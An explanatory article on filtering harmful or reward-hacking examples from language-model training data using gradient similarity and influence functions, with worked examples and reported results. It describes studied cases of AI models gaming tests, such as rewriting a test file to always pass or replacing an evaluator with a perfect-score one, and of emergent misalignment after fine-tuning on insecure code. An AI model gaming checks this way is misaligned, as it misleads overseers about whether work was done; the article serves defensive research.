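# Filtering Harmful or Reward-Hacking Training Examples by Gradient Similarity

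## How one training example changes a model

Gradient-similarity filtering is a method for removing unwanted examples from a language model's training data. Training on an example shifts the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, in some direction. Developers can compute that direction before training on the example. If it nearly matches the direction that produces an unwanted behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice or cheating on a test, they can drop the example even when its text seems harmless. Researchers have tried this on ordinary fine-tuning datasets and on the answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

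### Loss, gradient and update step

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a training example. For a response y to a prompt x it is a standard sum, which Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, write as

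L(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The loss is computed by taking the probability that the model gave to each token in the response, based on the tokens before it, and adding up the negative logarithms. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Now nudge a single parameter. The loss rises or falls a little. The gradient collects these rates of change, one for each parameter, and so amounts to an arrow in parameter space, a space with as many axes as the model has parameters. The per-example gradient is the arrow for one training example alone: the direction in which that example's loss changes fastest. It points uphill, toward higher loss, and training moves the other way. In its plainest form an update step is

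θ ← θ − α·g,

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient averaged over a batch of examples, and α for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Afterwards the model gives the responses in that batch a slightly higher probability than before.

Since g is an average, each example contributes its own gradient divided by the batch size. Removing an example removes this term from the sum. This calculation is exact for only one step, because once the parameters have changed, every other example's gradient is somewhat different too.

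### Two ways of training

In supervised fine-tuning, developers further train a model that has already learned from a large body of text, using prompts paired with responses for it to imitate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used a fairly typical set-up of 5,400 coding examples, one pass through the data, batches of 128, and a loss that counts only the response tokens. That comes to 43 update steps, and each example in a full batch contributes less than one percent of its step. A single example therefore changes the model very little, but thousands of examples whose gradients share a direction can change it a lot, because their effects add up while unrelated ones largely cancel.

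Schreiber and Goldstein trained their models, the largest of which has 671 billion parameters, using LoRA. This method freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Computing gradients also takes less computation with LoRA, because they are needed only for the added parameters.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on responses it generates itself instead of imitating fixed ones. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a loop in which the model generates responses to a set of prompts, a scorer rates them, the optimiser takes a gradient step based on the ratings, and the changed model generates the next responses. Each such response, or sequence of actions, is called a rollout. The scorer can be another model or something as simple as a suite of software tests.

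The update uses the rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, gets the expected score from a group of rollouts for the same prompt. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the formula as the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Suppose a model attempts a programming task four times. One attempt passes the tests and gets a reward of 1, and the other three fail and get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure has about −0.58. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing.

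The advantage multiplies the direction that makes the rollout more likely. A rollout with a positive advantage works like a fine-tuning example with extra weight, while a negative advantage pushes the parameters the opposite way, making the response less likely. Any filter for rollouts has to account for this sign, since training already discourages a bad rollout with a negative advantage. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, so the good and bad parts of a rollout get the same credit.

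### Reward hacking

If the one attempt in four that passed did so by rewriting the tests, its advantage would still be +1.73. Rewriting the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is measured, without doing the intended task.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built almost exactly this situation in *Countdown-Code*. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression into one file, and a second file, test.py, checks it. The model can edit both files. If it changes the check to always return True, it gets a training reward of 1 even if the arithmetic is wrong. The researchers can detect this hack by evaluating the expression themselves.

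Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then tried fine-tuning the models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, of which roughly 1.2 percent contained hacks. After that, several models that had been resistant began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended up hacking in over 96 percent of its final test answers. Susceptibility varied a good deal, and Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout. The researchers had already filtered the solutions in the usual way, by keeping only those that passed the tests, but the hacks remained because they passed too.

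The behaviour also occurs outside toy problems. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes OpenAI's o3 replacing a contest evaluator with code that always returned a perfect score. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave current coding models hard repair tasks in a sandbox with all leaked answers removed, and nearly every model still searched for them. Neither METR nor Gui observed hacking in training, since a model earns no reward in an outside evaluation. Both infer that the models learned the habit in training environments with similar flaws, which seems likely, though neither could inspect the training.

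### Harm that the text does not show

A careful reader of the code can at least see a hack. Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data becomes broadly harmful, is stranger. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the best-known case at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The training data consists of 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code that contains a security flaw. After fine-tuning on such data, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The OpenAI group also produced the effect with reinforcement learning by rewarding a model for incorrect answers.

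Schreiber and Goldstein asked two versions of one model to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed this effect consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

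Nothing in the code mentions guns or betrayal. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a typical flaw with a one-line command that gives every user of a computer permission to alter a file. A toxicity classifier would not flag it, and a busy human reviewer might well miss it. In an earlier experiment, the broad misalignment did not appear when the prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, so the code alone cannot be the cause. The harmful lesson seems to come from combining an ordinary request with an answer that hides a defect. Schreiber and Goldstein found the largest effect in GPT-4o on tests of deception, which they take as a hint that the model may treat undisclosed flaws as something close to deceit.

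A gradient can reflect the combination of prompt and response because the loss depends on both, so the same code produces a different gradient after a different request. Experiments are needed to tell whether that gradient points toward the later misbehaviour. Reddy and colleagues found that it does so clearly in one model and only faintly in another.

### Two arrows and an angle

If a model had just two parameters, its parameter space would be a plane, and gradients could be drawn on it as arrows. One arrow would show the reference direction, the gradient (or set of gradients) that represents the behaviour to block. A second arrow from the same point would show the gradient of a candidate training example. The filter measures the angle between these two arrows.

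Suppose the reference arrow runs 4 units right and 3 up. An example whose arrow runs 3 right and 4 up is 16 degrees away, so a small update on it will also make the unwanted behaviour more likely. An arrow running 3 left and 4 up is at right angles to the reference, so a small update on that example leaves the behaviour roughly unchanged. An arrow running 4 left and 3 down points in the opposite direction to the reference, so training on that example makes the behaviour less likely. The similarity score measures this as either the cosine of the angle (0.96, 0 and −1 here) or the inner product, which also depends on the arrows' lengths. The arithmetic is the same with billions of parameters but takes far more computation.

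Anyone who builds such a filter has to settle four things:

- the score to compute
- the reference direction
- the threshold at which to remove an example
- the moment in training at which the filter runs

Reddy and colleagues scored examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against unsafe responses from a safety dataset, using the inner product of compressed gradients. They then removed the highest-scoring 20 percent. They did this before training, in one pass over 939,343 examples. Their filter is offline, meaning that it scores a whole dataset before training or at one fixed checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training).

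An online filter scores examples during training, using the current model, before they go into an update. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) collects a round of rollouts, drops those with the lowest scores, trains on the rest, and repeats this with fresh rollouts from the improved model. It computes all the scores in a round with the parameters from the start of that round, so they don't reflect updates made during it. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a similar method to language models. It averages the gradient over a set of answers that people preferred, uses this average as a reference for good behaviour, and keeps only the rollouts with a positive estimated effect.

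A filter that scores every example at one saved checkpoint is offline, even if the examples are rollouts from a reinforcement learning run. An offline filter takes less compute, and people can examine the removals before training continues, but its scores come from a model that further training will change. An online filter has more current scores but has to recompute them in every round.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

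Take ten invented examples, four bad and six good, in order of their similarity to an unwanted behaviour.

| Example | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| In fact | bad | bad | good | bad | good | good | bad | good | good | good |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The bad example scores higher in 20 of the 24 possible bad-good pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

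AUC measures how well the scores rank bad examples above good ones, so it is 0.83 in this example wherever the developers set the threshold for removal. If they remove everything above 0.6, which is A to D, three of the four removed examples are bad, so the precision (the share of removed examples that are bad) is 75 percent. They also remove one of the six good examples, a false positive rate of 17 percent, and leave the bad example G in the data. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches G, but precision falls to 57 percent and the false positive rate rises to 50 percent.

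Precision also depends on how common bad examples are. They make up four in ten examples here, but only about one in eighty in the fine-tuning data of Khalifa and colleagues. On data like theirs, a filter that caught three quarters of the bad examples and removed a sixth of the good ones would have a precision of about 5 percent, meaning that about 19 of every 20 examples it removed would be good.

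## Deriving the similarity score from the effect of removing an example

The effect of a training example on a model can be measured exactly by training the model twice, once with the example and once without it, and comparing the results. The difference in the behaviour of interest is the example's leave-one-out effect. A filter should remove the examples whose absence would make the model behave better, so the leave-one-out effect is the right quantity to filter on. The similarity score estimates this effect with less compute than retraining, but each step of the derivation adds an assumption that can fail.

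Nobody computes the leave-one-out effect for a whole dataset. For Tulu 3, the dataset that Reddy and colleagues filtered, computing it exactly would take more than 900,000 extra training runs. Even those runs would not be enough, because training on the same data in a different order changes the model slightly, and removing one example in a million usually changes it less. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a filter for fine-tuning data, defines the effect as an average over all such randomness, which multiplies the number of runs needed.

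### The effect of a single step

Suppose a model with parameters θ takes one plain update step on a single example z. Let g_z be the gradient of that example and g_ref the gradient of the loss on some reference responses. With learning rate α, the step moves the parameters by −α·g_z. If the step is small, the slope of the reference loss at θ is enough to predict how that loss will change:

L_ref(θ − α·g_z) ≈ L_ref(θ) − α·(g_ref · g_z).

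The error is of order α², so halving the learning rate cuts it to about a quarter. Training on z lowers the reference loss by about α times the inner product of the two gradients, so skipping z leaves the loss higher by about that amount. Since α is the same for every example in the step, a filter can omit it and rank examples by the inner product.

For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. The harmful response that serves as the reference has a loss of ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)², so it becomes more likely as both parameters approach 1. A training example with loss ½(a − 1)² has the gradient (−1, 0) at the start, and the reference gradient is (−1, −1), so their inner product is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that one step on this example will lower the reference loss by 0.1. The step moves a to 0.1 and the reference loss falls from 1 to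 0.905, so the prediction is about 5 percent too large. With a learning rate of 1, the formula predicts a fall of 1, but the actual fall is 0.5.

Whether a high score is good or bad depends on the reference.

| Gradient used as reference | Effect of training on a high-scoring example | Examples to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on harmful responses | Harmful responses become more likely | Highest scores |
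| Loss on safe responses | Safe responses become more likely | Lowest scores |
| A safety rating (higher is safer) | The rating falls | Highest scores |

In the last row, positive similarity marks an example as harmful, even though the reference also represents good behaviour. Training changes the parameters to reduce the example's loss, so if the loss and the safety rating rise in the same direction, training lowers both. GradShield works this way. For a rollout, a negative advantage also reverses the sign of the score.

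### From one step to a whole run

Training consists of many such steps, and the same example may appear in several of them. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed adding up the one-step scores. Their method, TracIn, gives each example the score

TracIn(z) = (1/b) Σₜ αₜ · (g_ref(θₜ) · g_z(θₜ)),

where the sum runs over the steps whose batch contains z, and b is the batch size. Both gradients come from the parameters at step t. In an idealised version, with one example per step and the exact change in loss in place of the estimate, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the reference loss over the run.

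Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The estimated effects of the training steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. Because this tested whole batches, it doesn't show that the method correctly divides the effect among the examples in a batch.

Saving the parameters at every step takes too much storage, so in practice TracIn uses a handful of checkpoints, and the choice of checkpoints affects which examples it finds. When the researchers looked for mislabelled photographs, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one. They also found the last checkpoints less informative, because gradients shrink once the loss has flattened out.

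TracIn explains a model that has already been trained, so a filter based on it would have to train once, score the examples and train again. GradShield derives a score that doesn't require the first training run. Hu and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out effect on safety equals the learning rate α times the average inner product over the parameters that fine-tuning passes through, plus an error of order n·α² for n steps. The error grows relative to the effect in proportion to n·α, so the approximation is less accurate for long runs and high learning rates. They then replace the average with a single score computed on the original model. Their filter works offline. The provider fine-tunes on the full dataset, tests the result for safety and filters only if it fails, by scoring the dataset on the original model, removing examples and fine-tuning again from the start.

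### What curvature corrects

An older derivation begins at the other end, with a model that has finished training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the method from statistics. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all N examples cancel out. Without z they no longer balance, and the parameters slide until they do. Koh and Liang estimate where the parameters end up, and removing z then changes the reference loss by about

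(1/N) · g_refᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. (Papers often print this formula with a minus sign, because they give it for adding weight to z instead of removing it.)

Suppose the reference gradient is (1, 1) and two examples, P and Q, have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). The plain inner products are 3 and 1, so P looks more important. Suppose also that the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. Dividing each term of the inner product by the curvature along its parameter gives 0.3 for P and 2 for Q, which reverses the order. Removing P barely changes the first parameter because moving it would sharply raise the loss on many other examples. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. When they left the Hessian out of the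 scores for a simple digit classifier, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

The correction requires inverting the Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, and the number of operations grows with the cube of the parameter count. Researchers therefore approximate it, commonly with K-FAC, which builds the curvature of each layer from two much smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used approximate curvature on language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

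Most gradient filters drop the Hessian. Replacing H with the identity matrix reduces the formula to the inner product again, up to a constant. One reason to do this is that it saves computation. Another is that the classical formula describes small changes around a trained model, which a filter that runs before training doesn't have.

### Why scores do not add up

The two-parameter model from earlier also shows what happens when examples overlap. Its training set now contains two identical examples, D1 and D2, each with loss ½(a − 1)², and a third example, U, with loss ½(b − 1)². As in many training set-ups, we add a small penalty, 0.05·(a² + b²), that pulls both parameters toward zero. We train to the minimum, and the model is simple enough that we can also retrain it exactly.

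| Examples left out | a | b | Loss on harmful response | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.005 | |
| D1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| U | 0.952 | 0 | 0.501 | 0.496 |
| D1 and D2 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.504 | 0.499 |

Leaving out only D1 or only D2 hardly makes the harmful response less likely, because the model still learns the same thing from the other copy. Leaving out U has about 165 times as much effect as leaving out either copy alone, but slightly less effect than leaving out both. The separate effects of D1 and D2 sum to 0.006, about 1 percent of their joint effect.

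Real datasets contain many near-copies. The fine-tuning data of Khalifa and colleagues included nearly 190 reward hacks, and removing any one would probably have changed little. Pruthi and colleagues argue more generally that leave-one-out is a poor target when the data contain duplicates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, says the functions may miss redundancy within a group of sentences.

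The inner product works better here. At the start of training it is exactly 1 for D1, D2 and U, so a filter would remove all three. It overcounts the copies, whose scores sum to 2 while U's is only 1, but this doesn't matter to a developer who wants the behaviour gone.

The score depends on when the filter runs. At the end of training, the inner product for D1 is only 0.002, because the model already fits that example almost perfectly and the example's gradient is close to zero. Once a model has fully learned an unwanted behaviour, the examples that taught it can therefore get low scores. Hu and colleagues give this as a reason to compute the scores with the original model, which hasn't yet learned to be harmful.

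### More than one minimum

The classical formula is exact only for an infinitesimal change to a strictly convex loss, which has a single minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, and retraining without z may end in a different one for reasons that have little to do with z.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, deleted one random training example at a time and compared the predicted change in test loss with the actual change. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was −0.55 when they retrained from the original starting point and 0.22 when they continued from the trained parameters. It was 0.98 when they instead moved the model away from z while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to what they were. Influence functions thus accurately predict the effect of this constrained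 change, which few people had intended to predict. Koh and Liang had reported a correlation of 0.86 for a network with 2,616 parameters, but they too had continued from the trained parameters.

Someone filtering data before fine-tuning needs to know how the model would turn out if it were fine-tuned from the beginning without the removed examples. Fine-tuning is probably a milder case than the ones Bae and colleagues tested, since every run begins from the same pretrained model and usually stays near it. The number of examples removed is a bigger worry, because the error from treating the change as infinitesimal rose sharply as Bae and colleagues deleted more examples, and Reddy and colleagues removed 20 percent of their dataset. A score can still rank examples usefully when many are removed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed,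 and removing the most influential sentences reduced grammatical accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

### Adam and the length of the run

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, in which the step is proportional to the gradient. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption unrealistic, and Pruthi and colleagues note that their formula has to change for other optimisers. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. It averages recent gradients and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. A parameter whose gradient is usually around 0.01 therefore moves about as far as one whose gradient is usually around 1. The plain inner product gives the first parameter about a hundredth of the weight it has in real training.

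Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. To find the true effect of an example, they left it out of one update step, replayed the rest of the run with the same batches, and measured the change in final loss on a validation example. They then estimated this effect by following the change through all the later steps, once with the formula for plain gradient descent and once with a new formula for AdamW. The table gives each estimate's rank correlation with the true effect, where 1 means the orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

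| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Small image network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |

Using the right optimiser roughly doubles the correlation for the language models. The image network has the largest relative gain, sixfold, but its estimate is still nearly useless. The estimate for Llama at the higher learning rate isn't much better.

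Most of the remaining error comes from treating each later step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, the same two factors as in the GradShield bound. Near the end of a run, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates on the digit networks. The formula can therefore be accurate over a few steps even where its predictions over many steps are mostly noise.

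Deng and colleagues then used the scores to choose training data. Their online filter scored each candidate at the current parameters by its expected effect a few steps later. The offline version completed a full training run, scored examples over the whole run, and retrained from scratch on the selection. In four settings, the online filter matched or beat the offline one while estimating effects only 2 to 10 steps ahead. The best distance depended on the learning rate. On the digits, it was 5 steps at 10⁻² and 25 at 10⁻⁴. They add that offline selection can still compete when the learning rate is low or the training is short, as is true of much fine-tuning.

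These experiments selected for low validation loss, not for safety, and did not include reinforcement learning. *A Snapshot of Influence* points out that in reinforcement learning, training on a rollout also changes the model that generates the next rollouts. The score leaves out this effect.

### Tests on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known negative result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones. Then, for a set of harmful test responses, they ranked the training examples by influence and checked whether a harmful one came first.

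On Llama 2, the plain inner product of gradients succeeded 95 percent of the time when half the training data was harmful, 29 percent when a quarter was harmful, and 0.1 percent when 8 percent was harmful. Two methods that estimate the curvature did little better with 8 percent harmful data, succeeding 0.3 and 7.3 percent of the time. Comparing the model's internal activations instead of gradients succeeded about 97 percent of the time at every proportion.

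A filter, however, has to find all the harmful examples, not just rank one of them first. Li and colleagues also counted how many of the 20 harmful examples were among the top 20. With 8 percent harmful data, ranking by activations found 51 percent of them on Llama 2 and 16 percent on Mistral, while ranking by gradients found 13 and 11 percent, respectively. On Mistral, neither method found enough to make a usable filter.

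The first of Li and colleagues' three explanations is that the curvature correction has almost no effect in practice. Researchers add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, and when the loss is flat in most directions, the inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This argument is weakened by the fact that common approximations build the Hessian from the training gradients themselves, so those gradients lie in directions where the loss does curve. The second explanation is that fine-tuning may not have reached a minimum, which makes the gradients unreliable.

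Their third and most fundamental objection is that parameter changes do not track behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests with which a model complies) rose by 0.24 points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data. This is a good argument against measuring distance, but a similarity score measures movement along one particular direction, and two changes of equal length can differ completely in how far they move along it.

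Later work suggests that much of the trouble came from how researchers set up the scores. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on small GPT-2 models. They trained models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical construction, kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether the sentences ranked among the ten most influential. The best method's share of correct hits was 86 percent for one construction but only 30 percent for another, and at most 35 percent for facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods, and K-FAC was the most consistent overall. Curvature therefore helps, at least in models of this size trained from scratch.

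Many of the examples wrongly identified as influential were similar to the correct ones. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could count as influential. A safety filter making the same mistake would remove an acceptable example that shares its subject or format with a harmful one.

One remedy is to use the difference between two gradients as the reference. The gradient of a harmful response reflects its topic, length and style as well as its harmfulness, and subtracting the gradient of a nearly identical harmless response cancels most of what the two share. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one. For two of the four constructions, using the correct sentence alone was not enough. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, similarly found that standard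 influence scores mostly missed poisoned images. These images stood out when the researchers altered the test image and its label and measured how far each training image's score fell.

GradShield's safety rating is also a contrast. It takes the model's raw score for "I" as the first word of its answer, which usually begins a refusal, and subtracts the score for "Sure". Hu and colleagues cite the 2024 results as a reason to avoid classical influence functions. Their filter differs from the versions in that test in both the reference it uses and when it scores examples.

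## Cosine or inner product, and the cost of per-example gradients

The one-step derivation gives the inner product, but many filters divide it by the lengths of the two gradients and rank examples by the cosine instead, which can reverse their order. Suppose the reference direction is (1, 0).

| Example's gradient | Length | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

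Ranking by inner product removes the first example, because a step on it moves the model six times as far toward the unwanted behaviour. Ranking by cosine removes the second instead, since a step on that one moves the model only toward the unwanted behaviour. A step on the first example also moves the model 4 units in an unrelated direction, possibly toward a useful skill, and removing the example loses that too. An example with gradient (0.0005, 0) also has a cosine of 1, but removing it would achieve almost nothing.

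### What makes a gradient large

Much of the variation in gradient size is unrelated to harm. A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and tokens the model assigned low probability usually contribute more. The size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens if their gradients point in unrelated directions, and in proportion to the number of tokens if they all point the same way. Long responses therefore tend to have inner products of larger magnitude.

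Many training set-ups divide the loss by the number of tokens, which reverses the length bias. Unrelated token gradients then average out, so a long response has a smaller gradient than a short one. A score meant to predict the effect of training has to use the same loss normalization as the training.

Faulty data can also produce large gradients. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing training data, notes that rules favouring large losses or gradients also flag corrupted examples. An inner-product filter could likewise use part of its removal quota on garbled text.

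The opposite problem occurs late in training. In the two-parameter model from the previous section, the inner product for the duplicated example D1 was almost zero by the end of training, but its cosine fell only from 0.71 to 0.46. Someone searching for the cause of a behaviour the model has already learned would find D1 more easily with the cosine.

### Both scores on the same data

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the two scores on a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. For the safety tests, they mixed unsafe examples from one source at a time into 10,000 ordinary conversations, using 97 from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response and 70 from JailbreakBench. They used another 10 to 30 unsafe examples from the same source as references. They fine-tuned models on these mixtures with LoRA and scored the examples offline, at a single checkpoint.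 In a harder version, the training data also contained 66 to 121 safe responses to harmful requests, such as refusals.

They measured detection by AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against the share of bad examples found. This is roughly the average precision as the filter's threshold is lowered until every bad example is caught. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of bad examples, here less than 0.01. The table gives averages over the three datasets. LESS rescales gradients as Adam does before computing a cosine score. The last column compares the model's internal activations instead of gradients.

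| Model | Refusals added | Inner product | Cosine | LESS | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | No | 0.522 | 0.584 | 0.704 | 0.672 |
| Pythia 1B | Yes | 0.326 | 0.466 | 0.515 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 0.550 | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 0.302 | 0.510 | 0.481 | 0.597 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.371 | 0.567 | 0.627 | 0.989 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.234 | 0.442 | 0.372 | 0.585 |

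The cosine beat the inner product in all six averages. On the two smaller models, it also beat two inner-product methods that correct for curvature. But the advantage doesn't hold for every dataset. On ToxicChat with the 8B model and no added refusals, the inner product scored 0.470 and the cosine 0.280. On JailbreakBench without refusals, both methods were nearly perfect for the 1B models.

Adding refusals hurt every gradient score. On JailbreakBench with Pythia, the cosine fell from 1.000 to 0.434 because the gradient methods misclassified many refusals as unsafe. A refusal shares its subject and often its style with the harmful response it replaces. WildGuard, a text classifier trained to recognise unsafe content, barely changed, with averages of 0.827 and 0.817.

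Jiao and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task, and their results on other tasks support this. When they traced false facts back to the training examples that taught them, ranking by cosine on the 8B model put 63 percent of the relevant examples in the top 50, compared with 23 percent for the inner product. Ranking by activations did as well as the cosine. But when they used the cosine to select fine-tuning data for a general-knowledge test, the resulting model scored 58.4 percent, below the 60.2 percent average for models trained on random selections.

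AUPRC also counts a harmless-looking example as a mistake even if training on it would make the model less safe, which is the effect the inner product estimates. Jiao and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the 30 highest-scoring examples and retraining, without the added refusals. LESS gave the lowest attack success rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, ahead of WildGuard and activations, although both had often detected the labelled examples better. In one case, the model trained after filtering with LESS had a lower attack success rate (22.7 percent) than a model trained on no unsafe examples (32.0 percent). LESS may have found ordinary conversations that weaken safety, or the difference may be noise. Jiao and colleagues did not retrain after filtering with the plain inner product, so it could still be worse at recognising unsafe examples but better at predicting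 their effect.

### How ordinary tokens dilute the signal

Even a thoroughly harmful response consists mostly of ordinary words. Suppose the reference and each token's gradient have length 1, ten harmful tokens point exactly along the reference, and the ordinary tokens point at right angles to it and to each other. The cosine for the whole response is 0.71 with 100 ordinary tokens and 0.30 with 1,000. The inner product is 10 in both cases if the loss is summed over tokens, but it falls from 0.09 to 0.01 if the loss is averaged.

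The reference responses also contain ordinary tokens, which can produce false matches. *Concept Influence* describes how influence functions highlighted groups of examples about tax or legal frameworks simply because such terms appeared in the prompt.

Pan, Shi and colleagues encountered this problem in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) with DABUF, an offline filter that takes the cosine between compressed LoRA gradients. DABUF can use a model's own unsafe responses as the reference, but long responses mix unsafe content with much ordinary language. Replacing them with verified unsafe examples raised AUPRC from 0.047 to 0.520 in one test and from 0.354 to 0.741 in another. Jiao and colleagues found a larger difference with Pythia on JailbreakBench, where the cosine scored 1.000 using held-out examples as references and 0.003 using the model's responses.

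A model's own responses can still work as references. Reddy and colleagues used them to separate insecure from secure code, with an AUC of 0.865 on Mistral and 0.604 on Qwen. They kept only responses that a stronger model judged clearly misaligned. The two sets of code were also closely matched, unlike the examples in a real dataset, so ordinary tokens would have affected both sets about equally.

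*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* presents a revised version of DABUF's method that distinguishes the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from neutral ones, such as stop words and harmless facts. The method reduces the noise from neutral tokens in both the training examples and the references, and it works with either gradients or activations. This improved the detection of jailbreak data and gender bias, and the method outperformed the best existing detectors, most of which are trained moderation classifiers.

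Coalson, Bae and colleagues, in *IF-GUIDE*, scored individual tokens. They first tried scoring whole documents, with a curvature correction, on a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text. They scored the data offline with the trained model, removed the documents with the most influence on toxic output, and retrained from scratch. Removing half the data reduced toxicity by only 33 percent and raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 21 percent.

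They then subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic responses from that of toxic ones, and split each document's score into contributions from each token, which is possible because the loss is a sum over tokens. The method selects tokens scoring above the 99th percentile, along with their immediate neighbours, up to 2 percent of the data. Their toxicity measure fell from 0.557 to 0.101, partly because they trained the model to make the selected tokens less likely instead of just removing them.

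### Inner products without gradients

All these scores require per-example gradients, which ordinary training never stores because it needs only their sum. For a model with a billion parameters, each gradient takes 2 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so storing one for every example in a batch of 32 would take 64 gigabytes.

The structure of a linear layer offers a way around this. Most of a language model's parameters are in such layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. For each token, the forward pass gives the layer an input vector a. The backward pass, which works through the network from the last layer to the first, gives it an error vector δ, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. That token's gradient for the weights is the outer product δaᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢaⱼ. The gradient of the whole example is the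 sum of these matrices over its tokens:

G = Σₜ δₜ aₜᵀ.

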